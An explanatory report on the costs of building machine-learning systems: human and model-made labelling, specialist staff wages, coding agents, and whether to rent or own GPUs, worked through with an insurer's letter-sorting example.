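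The Chinese report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026) explains why AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work. Chatbots trained on simple ratings had learned to sound clever without being reliable. Programming was an exception because a computer can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a long list of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and then someone else reviewed it. At $45 an hour, the starting rate in the advertisement that led one worker to Mercor, a three-hour task costs $135 before review, compared with 2.5 cents for a six-second image tag.

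Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $1.5 billion a year, or about $133 per contractor per day. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* put the median advertised rate across the whole market at $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150.

Estimates of total spending are less reliable. Lu, writing on a recruitment company's blog, puts this spending at roughly $1 billion a year per leading AI lab, citing a 2025 magazine investigation. The same post puts the entire market for data collection and labelling at $3.77 billion in 2024. Four labs spending $1 billion each would exceed that total, so the two figures probably cover different things.

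An ordinary business seldom needs thousands of ideal answers, but it may need a few hundred for testing, and it now competes with AI labs for the people who can write them. Pay may also depend on how many professionals need the work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) found many professionals who had lost jobs or finished advanced degrees in a poor job market. If hiring recovers, specialist labels could get more expensive.

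### Paying the people who wrote the text

Language model developers pay very little for most of their training text because they copy it from the web. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write that text from scratch. They assumed that writers type 30 words a minute without pausing to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about $2.14 per thousand words, or $2.1 billion for a trillion words.

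For 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, the training text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training itself. It would have cost 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. For three of the ten companies examined, the cost of the text would have exceeded a year's revenue.

The estimate is deliberately low for the cost of writing the text. By the same method, the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560, while its publisher put the real investment in the 15th edition at $32 million. But a fair payment for one more use of existing text could be far below the cost of writing it afresh, because people wrote most of it for other purposes, which it still serves, and its owners can license the same article to several developers. Kandpal and Raffel's figures are better support for their moral argument, that developers rely on an enormous amount of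 unpaid work, than predictions of what developers will pay.

Some developers already pay for training data through licensing agreements with Reddit and with publishers such as Wiley and The Atlantic. If courts or laws required such payments for most of the web, businesses that rent language models would probably pay part of the cost through higher prices.

### Do data scientists spend 80% of their time preparing data?

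The evidence for this very common saying is thin. *Data Engineering* puts the share at 60–80% and credits "various industry surveys" without naming one, but the caption to its own chart gives "up to 60%". A reader can't tell how many people answered, what their jobs were, or whether "preparation" included collecting data and waiting for permission to use it. Sambasivan and colleagues, whose paper is about data work, write only of "inordinate amounts of time".

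Preparation probably takes up a large part of many projects, given the number of steps. But the 80% figure covers only data scientists' time, so it isn't the share of total cost, which also includes labellers, software engineers and computing. The figure must also vary widely between a firm with a clean database and one with paper records in a warehouse. A firm can get a more useful number by having its specialists log their hours during the first project.

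## Can models or smarter sampling replace human labellers?

Models can now do most of the labelling for many tasks, but people still have to label enough examples to measure how often the models are wrong. At the $11.58 per complicated letter worked out above, the insurer would pay about $116,000 for 10,000 labels. It could reduce that bill by choosing more carefully which letters to label, writing rules, starting from a pretrained model, or having a language model read the letters.

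### Labelling the hardest examples first

In active learning, people label only the examples for which a model's predictions are least certain. The insurer's clerks would first label a small batch of letters. Its specialists would train a model on that batch and run it on the rest, giving each letter a probability for each department. The clerks would then label the 50 or so letters where no department's probability is clearly highest, and the specialists would retrain the model. They would repeat this until the budget ran out or the accuracy stopped rising.

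In theory, choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number needed. MIT's course notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* describe a case where the error shrinks like $1/n$ with $n$ random labels and like $2^{-n}$ with well-chosen ones. Taken literally, an error of 1% needs 100 random labels or seven well-chosen ones. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises a Google method in which a language model labels everything and experts relabel only the examples where the categories overlap. In the best case, the method needed 10,000 times less training data.

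An independent test was much less encouraging. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained models to detect hostility to immigrants in comments on German parties' TikTok accounts. They tried four active learning methods for choosing which comments to label, over ten rounds of 50 labels each, and none reliably beat choosing at random. They think this is because a language model had already removed the comments that weren't about immigration, so a random pick was usually informative. Active learning may do better when the interesting cases are rare and nobody has filtered the pool.

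Practitioners mostly like active learning, with reservations. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on language processing and collected details of 33 recent projects with human labellers. Respondents considered 91% of the projects successful, but said active learning was effective in only 67%. Their complaints included poor tools (24%) and the work of setting up active learning (21%). The survey probably overstates enthusiasm, since the researchers sent personal invitations to about 600 people who had published papers on active learning.

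The chosen examples also can't double as a test set, because they contain far too many hard cases.

### Writing rules instead of labels

Weak supervision replaces individual labels with rules that are often wrong. Someone who knows the insurer's mail might write a few dozen rules such as "if the letter contains 'invoice', choose billing". A program applies every rule to every letter, combines the results into one probable label per letter, and trains a model on those labels.

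The simplest way to combine the votes is to count them. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) describes a method that weights them, using a small hand-labelled set to measure how informative each rule is:

$$\frac{P(\text{billing}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{votes})}=\frac{P(\text{billing})}{P(\text{other})}\times\prod_i\frac{P(\text{vote}_i\mid\text{billing})}{P(\text{vote}_i\mid\text{other})}$$

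Suppose a third of all letters belong in billing, so the starting odds are 0.5. The word "invoice" appears in 60% of billing letters and 10% of others, a ratio of 6, and "bank account" appears in 30% and 10%, a ratio of 3. A letter with both has odds of 0.5 × 6 × 3 = 9, or a 90% chance of belonging in billing. The formula assumes the rules are independent. If two rules match the same phrase, the same evidence is counted twice and the result looks too certain.

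In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how many human labels the rules replace. They trained one model on rule-made labels and another on clean human labels, then increased the number of clean labels until the second model caught up. That took more than 1,000 labels for online banking questions in 77 categories, with 209 keyword rules. It took fewer than 200 on four of six older datasets, most of which have far fewer categories.

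The insurer has only three departments, so its case looks more like the older datasets. Two hundred letters cost $2,316 to label, which leaves little to pay a specialist to write and test rules. Rules make more sense for contracts, where 1,000 labels at $109 each cost $109,000. Rules are also easy to rerun when a category changes. Snorkel AI, which sells software for the method, describes a Google project published in 2019 that labelled 6.5 million examples in 30 minutes.

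### Starting from a pretrained model

A pretrained model has already learned a lot about language or images from other data, so it needs new labels only to learn the task. Thompson and colleagues' estimates for images, above, suggest that this saves a lot of data, but the estimates are very uncertain.

For text, Hakimi and colleagues fine-tuned four small pretrained models on human labels and scored them by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. With 3,800 labels, costing $316, the models scored 0.73 to 0.74. With labels for 530 randomly chosen examples, costing $44, they scored 0.68 to 0.70. Using 86% fewer labels therefore lowered the scores by only 0.02 to 0.05. The experiment included no model trained from scratch, so it doesn't measure what pretraining itself saved.

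This is the easiest saving to recommend, and most users of the other methods already start here.

### Having a language model do the labelling

Labelling with a model resembles hiring a labeller. Staff write instructions, list the allowed answers and send the model one document at a time. They compare its answers with human labels on a small set, revise the instructions, and then run the model on all the documents. A firm that plans to train its own model on the answers should first check that the vendor's terms allow it.

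Replacing human labellers with models became a popular idea in 2023, when Gilardi and co-authors found that ChatGPT labelled several kinds of political text more accurately than crowd workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Hakimi and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison, testing whether GPT-5.2's labels were good for training, which is what a buyer usually cares about. GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, or 0.1 cents each, while crowd workers cost 8.3 cents a label. Three of four small models scored higher when trained on all the GPT-5.2 labels than on 3,800 human ones, with the best of them scoring 0.771 compared with 0.726. The fourth scored lower, at 0.718 compared with 0.740.

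That makes the labels eleven times cheaper, but both approaches also needed a test set of 1,200 comments labelled by people. At the study's average price, this adds about $100 to each total, bringing them to roughly $128 and $416, and human labour accounts for most of the smaller one.

The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-5.2 flagged 30% of the pool when asked in one step whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, but 22% when asked first whether the comment mentioned immigrants or immigration policy and then whether it portrayed them negatively.

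A result from one task in German is weak evidence about other tasks. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide case by case. The test takes three human labels per item, swaps one for the model's, and measures how much the agreement changes. The model passes if the data show, with 95% confidence, that the swap raises disagreement by no more than a tenth. Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 35% of 201 pairings with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best of up to five prompts. The 47% is probably a little too high, since trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

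About 100 items are often enough for the test. The insurer would pay $1,500 (300 judgements at $5 each) to find out whether it can avoid a six-figure labelling bill.

### Where model labels go wrong

Even current models fail badly at some labelling tasks. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested 19 language models on 18 tasks. The best of them scored 31 out of 100 at rating empathy in peer-support conversations, where random guessing scores 33. A small model that other researchers had fine-tuned on human labels by 2023 scored 72. It also beat all 19 language models on emotion, humour, figurative language, implicit hate and politeness, but lost badly on several other tasks, such as recognising dialect features. Human examples are probably still most useful for tasks where the label depends on a particular team's rulebook.

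A model's errors can also be mostly in one direction. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the open-weight model Mistral labelled 60% of non-hateful tweets as hate speech, while another, Zephyr, tended to miss hateful ones. A system trained on either model's labels would learn that model's bias.

A second model can miss the first model's errors, because models can share mistakes. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) compares labels from three Claude 5.5 models using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 to 0.80 between models but only 0.46 to 0.52 between models and human coders. A human-labelled test set is still necessary to find the errors that all the models make.

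People are not always a reliable standard either. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, agreement was too low for either the human or the model labels to be good training data.

### What a mixed approach costs

Suppose the insurer has 100,000 complicated letters to label. A language model labels all of them at an assumed 1 cent each. People label a random sample of 1,000, plus every other letter where the model's confidence is low. If $u$ is the share of low-confidence letters, the cost in dollars is

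$$100{,}000\times0.01+11.58\times\big(1{,}000+99{,}000\,u\big).$$

| Low-confidence share | Letters people label | Total cost | Compared with all-human labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | $12,580 | 1% |
| 10% | 10,900 | $127,222 | 11% |
| 30% | 30,700 | $356,506 | 31% |
| 70% | 70,300 | $815,074 | 70% |
| All-human labelling | 100,000 | $1,158,000 | 100% |

Each extra percentage point of letters sent to people costs about $11,500, more than ten times the model bill. The price of the model therefore matters much less than how many letters it can handle alone. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) gives prices from $0.00002 to $0.28 per label. At 28 cents, the model bill would be $28,000, but the model would still pay for itself if it cut the low-confidence share by 2.4 percentage points.

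The insurer can use the random sample to estimate how many errors remain in the letters nobody read. If the model has low confidence in 10% of letters, it was confident about roughly 900 of the 1,000 sampled. If people find 36 errors among those 900, the estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% margin of about 1.3 points either way. That implies roughly 3,600 wrong labels among the 89,100 unread letters. Finding one of them by reading more of these letters would cost about $290 ($11.58 / 0.04), compared with $39 for finding an error among the low-confidence letters if 30% of their labels are wrong.

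All of this depends on the confidence scores being reliable. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a cheap model built to choose among fixed answers and report a confidence score. On the empathy task, Jev was right only 38% of the time when it reported at least 90% confidence.

A share of 10% may also be optimistic. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) gives a method for setting the confidence cut-off. The owner chooses a maximum error rate, experts label a random sample, and the method uses the sample to calculate how many labels it can safely leave to the model. With a limit of 5% errors and GPT-4o as the labeller, experts still had to label 72% to 86% of the items in three text tasks. With an image-recognition model labelling ImageNet photographs, they had to label 40%. GPT-4o is an old model now, and experts should have less to label with a model that makes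 fewer mistakes or judges its own confidence better.

The people who check should not see the model's answer first. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes research in which labellers who saw a model's suggestion tended to defer to it and worked no faster. The insurer should also fix the size of its random sample in advance. If it keeps checking letters and stops when the error rate looks good, the usual margin of error no longer holds. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) addresses this problem with confidence intervals that stay valid at any stopping point.

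### Correcting a total with a small human sample

Sometimes the owner doesn't need every label to be right. A manager may only want to know what share of last year's letters were complaints. Prediction-powered inference answers this by measuring the model's bias on a random human-labelled sample and subtracting it from the model's total. The formula, as given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), is

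$$\hat\theta=\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unsampled}}g+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{sampled}}\left(Z-\lambda g\right)$$

where $g$ is the model's label (1 for a complaint, 0 otherwise), $Z$ the human label, $L$ the number of letters in the sample and $U$ the number outside it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. At 0, it uses the human labels alone.

This example uses $\lambda=1$ and the same 1,000 sampled letters. The model labels 24% of the other 99,000 letters as complaints. In the sample, it labels 25% as complaints and people label 20%, so it overcounts by five points and the corrected estimate is 19%. If the model wrongly labels 7% of the letters as complaints and misses complaints in another 2%, the margin of error is about 1.8 points, against 2.5 points for the human labels alone. Reaching a 1.8-point margin without the model would take about 1,830 human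 labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls that total the effective sample size. At $11.58 a label, needing about 830 fewer labels saves about $9,600.

The correction repairs the total and leaves the individual labels as they were, so it doesn't help a firm that wants them for training.

It also can't fix every analysis. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 13 million model labels from 37 social-science tasks to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right than another's. Even the best of the 18 models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, most often by missing a real difference. Two correction methods related to the one above brought false discoveries down to the expected rate, but the share of real differences they missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. With only 100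 human labels and no model labels, the false-discovery rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of the two. If the manager wants to know whether complaints rose slightly after a price change, the insurer will probably have to pay for a larger human sample.

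## What specialist staff are needed, and what do they cost?

Engineering made up 83% of the total cost in the five-year example, so the staff plan is the first part of a budget to check. In the United States, one software developer costs an employer roughly $231,000 a year, including benefits, management and turnover. A typical project needs several developers for some months, then part of one developer's time for as long as the system runs.

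### Who does what

On the insurer's letter-sorting project, a data scientist would choose the type of model, run the trials and measure the errors. A machine-learning engineer would turn the best trial into a program that works reliably every day. A data engineer would build the software that pulls letters from the archive, cleans them and delivers them to the model. An MLOps engineer would install the model on the machines that run it, keep track of versions and set up the alarms for drift. Titles vary between firms, and in a small company one person may do most of these jobs.

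The other two roles need knowledge of the business. Domain experts, here senior clerks and claims managers, write the labelling rules and judge which errors matter. A product manager decides what the system is for, what to build first and whether it is good enough to launch.

| Role | During building | After launch | If the insurer rents the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Full time | A few weeks per retraining | Some help with testing |
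| Machine-learning engineer | Full time | Part time | A software developer can usually do it |
| Data engineer | Full time | Part time, more when a source changes | Part time |
| MLOps engineer | Before launch | Part time, for the system's whole life | Little, because the vendor runs the model |
| Domain expert | Several hours a week | Some hours a month | Much the same |
| Product manager | Part or full time | Part time | Part time |

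An insurer that rents a model could probably manage with one software developer, some of a product manager's time and the clerks who label the test letters. It would still need someone who understands basic statistics. If accuracy falls from 94% on one batch of 500 letters to 92% on the next, the drop could easily be due to chance, and a team that doesn't know this may spend a week looking for a fault.

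### What the jobs pay

The newest American wage figures, for May 2025, come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a survey of employers. It has no separate category for machine-learning engineers, MLOps engineers or product managers. The closest matches are probably software developers for machine-learning and MLOps engineers, database architects for data engineers and, more loosely, project management specialists for product managers.

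| Occupation | Average yearly wage | Wage ÷ 0.69 | Wage ÷ 0.785 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project management specialist | $110,740 | $160,500 | $141,100 |
| Data scientist | $126,800 | $183,800 | $161,500 |
| Database architect | $144,440 | $209,300 | $184,000 |
| Software developer | $148,100 | $214,600 | $188,700 |
| Computer research scientist | $153,930 | $223,100 | $196,100 |
| Computer systems manager | $192,160 | $278,500 | $244,800 |

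The last two columns are estimates of what the employer pays in wages and benefits combined. The next part explains why there are two estimates.

A tenth of American data scientists earn $67,240 or less and a tenth earn $199,130 or more, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 15-2051.00*. The median wage for the occupation was $120,230 in 2025, up almost 7% from the $112,590 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics gave for May 2024.

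Canadian pay is much lower. *Wages Machine Learning Engineer in Nova Scotia* (2025), from the government's Job Bank, gives a national median of C$46.15 an hour, or about C$96,000 a year, and a range of C$30.00 to C$69.74 an hour. That figure isn't specific to machine-learning engineers either, because the Government of Quebec's *Data Scientists* (2026) lists data engineers and data miners in the same official category. The recruitment firm Robert Half puts mid-level starting pay for an AI or machine-learning engineer in Canada at C$127,000, about a third above the official median. Recruiters mostly see hard-to-fill vacancies, so Robert Half's figures may suit a firm that is hiring better than one that already has its staff.

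The leading AI laboratories pay far more than an ordinary employer needs to budget for. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, ten times a software developer's average wage. Laboratories pay this to a few thousand people who build new general models. An insurer that wants a system to sort letters would hire from the wider market shown in the table.

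### From a wage to an employer's cost

Employers also pay for health insurance, pensions, payroll taxes and bonuses. In June 2026, wages made up 68.5% of what private employers spent on full-time workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). The usual rule is therefore to estimate the total cost by dividing the wage by about 0.69, which gives $214,600 for a developer who earns $148,100.

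That rule slightly overstates the cost of an employee on a yearly salary, because it counts paid leave twice. A yearly salary already includes paid leave, but the employer-cost figures treat it as a benefit and leave it out of the 69%. For private-sector professionals, the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts wages at 69.2% of the total and paid leave at 9.3%, so a yearly salary corresponds to 78.5%. Dividing by 0.785 gives $188,700 for the developer. Svanberg and colleagues used 0.69 to convert the yearly wages of the workers whom a model might replace, so they probably overstated the cost of human labour by about a tenth, which makes automation look slightly more attractive than it is.

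Management adds about $34,000 a year to the cost of each computer worker. This is the worker's share of a computer systems manager's $244,800, based on the American survey's ratio of 7.2 computer workers to each manager.

The annual cost of turnover per employee is the share of staff who leave each year multiplied by the cost of replacing one. If a recruitment agency charges 20% of salary ($29,600) and the new developer works at half speed for three months ($23,600), replacing a developer costs $53,200. The UK government's *State of digital government review* of January 2025 reports that between 6% and 15% of digital staff in the British civil service leave each year. At 15%, turnover adds about $8,000 a year per developer.

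The total is $188,700 + $34,000 + $8,000, or about $231,000, before the desk and the laptop. Doubling turnover would raise it by only 3%, but this method excludes delays while a post is empty and the knowledge lost when someone leaves. The UK review found that the civil service filled only about half of its advertised digital jobs in 2024, down from around 80% in 2020, and gave low pay as the main reason. A private firm that pays market rates should fill more of its posts, but it is still optimistic to assume that everyone will start on the first day.

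### The team behind the $1,765,000

The implementation cost in the five-year example comes from a six-month project, and an appendix to the paper by Svanberg and colleagues lists the team. Six IBM engineers worked full time at $40,000 a month each. Four of the client's own engineers spent 80% of their time on the project, at $16,666 a month each. One subject expert gave 5% of a working week, or about two hours.

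IBM's engineers account for $1,440,000 of the total, or 82%. They supplied 65% of the engineering time, at 2.4 times the client engineers' rate. Their rate of $40,000 a month comes to $480,000 a year, but this is a consultancy's price, so a buyer can learn little from it about what the engineers earned.

The table below shows the cost of the same hours, recalculated in two ways. In the first, the client's engineers cost $231,000 a year and IBM's multiple stays at 2.4. In the second, the client's own employees do all the work.

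| Staff | Work in years | Original cost | Current wages, with consultants | Current wages, employees only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six IBM engineers, or six employees | 3.0 | $1,440,000 | $1,663,200 | $693,000 |
| Four client engineers | 1.6 | $320,000 | $369,600 | $369,600 |
| Subject expert | 0.025 | $5,000 | $5,775 | $5,775 |
| **Total** | **4.6** | **$1,765,000** | **$2,038,575** | **$1,068,375** |

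The version with consultants is close to the $2,144,475 that Li and colleagues got by adjusting the same project's cost for rising wages. The employees-only version costs about half as much, but it assumes that new hires work as fast as IBM's specialists, which they almost certainly wouldn't at first. A new hire who worked at half speed for the first three months of a six-month project would get a quarter less work done.

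The list also seems to understate the staff needed. It has no product manager, and employing one half-time for six months would add about $35,000 in wages and benefits. Two hours a week from one expert may have been enough for a demand forecast built on existing sales records, but the insurer would need more because its managers have to write the labelling rules and settle disputes about them.

A project that can start from a nearly suitable model needs far fewer people. The "bare-bones" team in the same appendix has two engineers, each working 80% of their time, plus the expert. That is 0.8 years of engineering instead of 4.6, and it costs about $185,000 at current wages.

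### Hiring, retraining or contracting out

At 2.4 times an employee's cost, a contractor is cheaper only when a firm needs the person for less than five months a year and has no other work for an employee. Building a first system may meet both conditions. If the client in the IBM project had hired six people instead, their combined cost would have passed the consultants' bill after about 14 months. Hiring makes sense if the employees have a second project to move to.

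The multiple appears to be similar in Britain. The Stack's *HMG sees £45 billion jackpot if it gets IT right* reports the UK review's finding that contractors and consultants cost three times more than civil servants. The gap is probably smaller for a private firm, because the civil service pays software developers about 10% less than private employers, and operations engineers 35% less.

Organisations that contract out the work still need in-house staff to specify it, check it and take it over. Even with six consultants on the project, IBM's client supplied more than a third of the engineering time. *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential*, in Communications of the ACM, makes this argument about the American government and calls the ability to manage projects the minimum for outsourcing well. According to the UK review, Defra, the environment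 department, has no permanent team for AI and data science, so it outsources the development and then struggles to put the results to use.

Retraining works best for people who can already program. Three months of full-time study would cost the insurer about $58,000 in developer time, plus the course fee. This is close to the $53,200 cost of replacing a developer, and the retrained person already knows the mail system. But somebody else has to do the developer's old job, or that work is delayed.

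A clerk would be much harder to retrain as a data scientist. Most data scientists have at least a bachelor's degree in mathematics, statistics, computer science or a related field, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and some employers want a master's or a doctorate. Clerks who know the letters well are more useful to the project as domain experts, a role that takes days of training rather than years.

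For an insurer that rents its model, the best choice is probably to retrain one or two of its own developers. Most of the work is ordinary programming and testing, and the developers will still be on staff when the vendor changes the model.

### Half an engineer for five years

After launch, IBM's engineers left, and the client's four engineers each spent 30% of their time on upkeep, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time jobs. The expert's work fell to about 30 hours a year.

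A smaller system might need half of one engineer's time. At $231,000 a year for a full-time engineer, that costs $115,500 a year, or $577,500 over five years. At the 5% discount rate used earlier, the present value is about $525,000, nearly three times the cost of the bare-bones team that built the system. A firm that budgets only for building the system would therefore cover about a quarter of the engineering cost.

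A job that takes half an engineer's time is also awkward to staff. At the consultants' rate, a half-time contractor costs $277,200 a year, more than a full-time employee. Most firms would do better to use a permanent engineer who does other work for the rest of the week. Splitting the job between two people would be better still, because the system wouldn't depend on one person who may resign. The client in the IBM project split its upkeep among four. However, everyone who shares the job has to keep up with how the system works.

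The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) lists an engineer, at on the order of $100,000 a year, as the first cost of keeping a model adapted to new conditions, followed by fresh data and computing.

### Do coding agents reduce the staff needed?

Coding agents are language models that write, run and correct programs with little supervision. They clearly save time on some tasks, but it is less certain whether they let a firm employ fewer people to build and maintain a model, because the best-known studies measured general programming.

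In the most careful early experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the trial in July 2025. It involved 16 programmers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. A manager who relies on the staff's own estimates could therefore mistake a slowdown for a time saving.

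That result is now mostly out of date because the tools have improved so much. In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up in which programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. These figures probably understate the benefit, since many participants kept tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI.

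Writing code faster can also create more work for the people who review it. In 2025, Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed records from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more code changes, but the time spent reviewing each change rose by 91%. The comparison wasn't randomised, so other differences between the teams may explain part of the result. Still, review is a job for senior engineers, the most expensive people on the team.

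The possible saving also depends on how much of the job is programming. Suppose engineers spend 40% of their time writing code and agents halve that time. The employees-only version of the IBM project would then save 20% of its engineering cost, or about $213,000. If extra review used up half of the time saved, the saving would be about $106,000. Agents can also help with other tasks, such as analysing errors or cleaning data, but staff would still have to reach agreement with the claims department on what counts as a complaint.

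Upkeep is harder to cut. If it takes half of one engineer's time, reducing that work by a fifth is worth about $105,000 over five years, but only if the firm can use the spare half-day a week for something else. The firm still needs someone who understands the system well enough to notice when an agent's repair is wrong.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 34% more data scientists in 2034 than in 2024, with about 23,400 openings a year, many of them to replace people who leave. Those projections start from 2024, before most firms had used a coding agent, so they don't settle how many staff a new system needs. A firm planning one now could budget for the full team, log the hours spent writing code, reviewing it and doing other work during the first two months, and then decide whether to make the last planned hire.

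## Is it cheaper to rent computing in the cloud or to own it?

Owning is cheaper if the machines stay busy. An Nvidia H100, a GPU that many firms use to run language models, costs its owner about $1.89 an hour, whether or not it is in use. If the same GPU rents for $3 an hour, the owner has to use it 63% of the time to break even. At $9 an hour, a typical price at the largest cloud companies, 21% is enough. Both thresholds rise a good deal once the owner also counts interest, hosting and staff.

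### What an owned GPU costs per hour

The $1.89 comes from Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, a study of AI agents that needed a fair price for the researchers' own machines. Their formula has one term for the hardware and one for electricity:

$$c=\frac{P\,(1-\rho)}{N\times Y\times 8760}+e\times W\times\text{PUE}$$

Here $P$ is the price of a server, $\rho$ the share of that price the owner recovers by reselling it, $N$ the number of GPUs in the server, and $Y$ the years of use, at 8,760 hours a year. In the second term, $e$ is the price of a kilowatt-hour and $W$ the power each GPU draws, in kilowatts. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the building's total electricity divided by the part that reaches the computers, so a PUE of 1.56 means cooling and other overheads add 56% to the electricity the computers use.

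Jiang and colleagues consider a $400,000 server with eight GPUs, or $50,000 per GPU. If the owner sells it after three years for a tenth of its price, each GPU loses $45,000 over 26,280 hours, or $1.71 an hour. Electricity adds 18 cents an hour (0.129 × 0.9 × 1.56), so it matters much less than the purchase price and the years of use. Doubling the price of electricity would add another 18 cents an hour, while keeping the server for five years instead of three would save 68 cents an hour.

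The paper also gives two cheaper scenarios, but their printed totals don't match their inputs. The inputs for used hardware at $38,000 per GPU give $1.41 an hour, not $1.51. The inputs for a large cloud company that pays $30,000 per GPU, keeps it for four years and has cheap power give $0.83 an hour, not $1.23.

In *Who Pays for Thinking?*, Feng and Stiller (2026) assume a server that is cheaper and lasts longer, but they count more kinds of cost. The table breaks down both estimates per GPU per calendar hour.

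| Cost per hour | Jiang and colleagues | Feng and Stiller |
|---|---|---|
| Server | $1.71 ($400,000, three years, 10% resale) | $0.81 ($285,000, five years, no resale) |
| Networking and storage hardware | – | $0.15 |
| Interest at 9.33% | – | $0.28 |
| Operations, at 3.5% of capital a year | – | $0.17 |
| Hosting | – | $0.29 |
| Electricity | $0.18 | priced separately |
| **Total** | **$1.89** | **$1.70** |

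Operations would have to cover repairs, and hosting is rent for space in a data centre. Feng and Stiller then divide the hourly cost by the share of hours the GPU is busy. This gives about $2.40 per busy hour at 70% use, $1.90 at 90% and $3.40 at 50%. The other paper's $1.89 doesn't include idle time. At 70% use it becomes $2.70, which is the figure to compare with $2.40.

The two totals are close mostly by coincidence, because one uses a high server price and the other includes extra items. A cautious buyer might assume the higher price and the shorter life, and also count interest, hosting, operations and electricity. An hour then costs $3.21.

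### What the same GPU costs to rent

A firm that rents a GPU pays for every hour the machine is on, whereas an API customer pays by the token. In *AquiLLM*, Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues (2026) checked GPU rental prices in September 2026 for research groups that might copy their document-search system. Specialist GPU clouds charged about $2 to $3.50 per H100-hour, and the largest cloud companies charged about $7 to $11.

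The low end of the second range is Microsoft's $6.98 and Amazon's $6.88 per GPU per hour. Amazon rents H100s only in groups of eight, at $55.04 an hour, so a firm that needs one GPU pays for all eight. The high end matches Google's list price of $88.49 an hour for eight, or $11.06 each, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). The same index found H100s for as little as $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces. These products aren't identical. Microsoft's machine, for example, has about twice the processors and memory of the one Boscoe and colleagues used.

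The break-even point follows from two bills. Over $H$ hours, an owner pays $cH$ whatever happens. A renter who pays $r$ an hour and needs the GPU for a share $u$ of the time pays $ruH$. The bills are equal when

$$u=\frac{c}{r}$$

| Rental price per hour | Break-even if owning costs $1.89 | Break-even if owning costs $3.21 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 95% | never |
| $3.00 | 63% | never |
| $3.50 | 54% | 92% |
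| $7.00 | 27% | 46% |
| $9.00 | 21% | 36% |
| $11.00 | 17% | 29% |

(An idle GPU draws little power, so the exact thresholds are slightly lower, for example 61% instead of 63%.)

On either estimate, owning is cheaper than renting at the largest clouds' list prices, even at fairly modest use. Compared with renting from a specialist cloud, owning can save money for a firm that buys its servers at a discount and keeps them for five years, but probably not for one that pays list price and replaces them after three.

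### How busy the machine will be

A system used only during office hours, eight hours a day on 22 weekdays, runs for at most 176 of the roughly 730 hours in a month, or 24%. Boscoe and colleagues put the cost of renting one H100 from a specialist cloud at $350 to $620 a month for office hours and $1,440 to $2,520 around the clock. An owned GPU at $1.89 an hour costs $1,380 a month either way, so renting from the specialist is cheaper for an office that closes at five. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on servers that hospitals run themselves, gives the example of a hospital that uses its server 12 hours a day, or 50% of the time, which is still short of the 63% threshold.

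The 70% in Feng and Stiller's estimate is an assumption, and a small organisation's figure may be far lower. *AquiLLM* describes an expected load of about seven people asking questions in bursts, with long gaps between them. A firm can find its own figure by renting for a few months and counting the hours in which it needed the machine. A rented GPU left on overnight by mistake wastes money, just as an idle owned one does.

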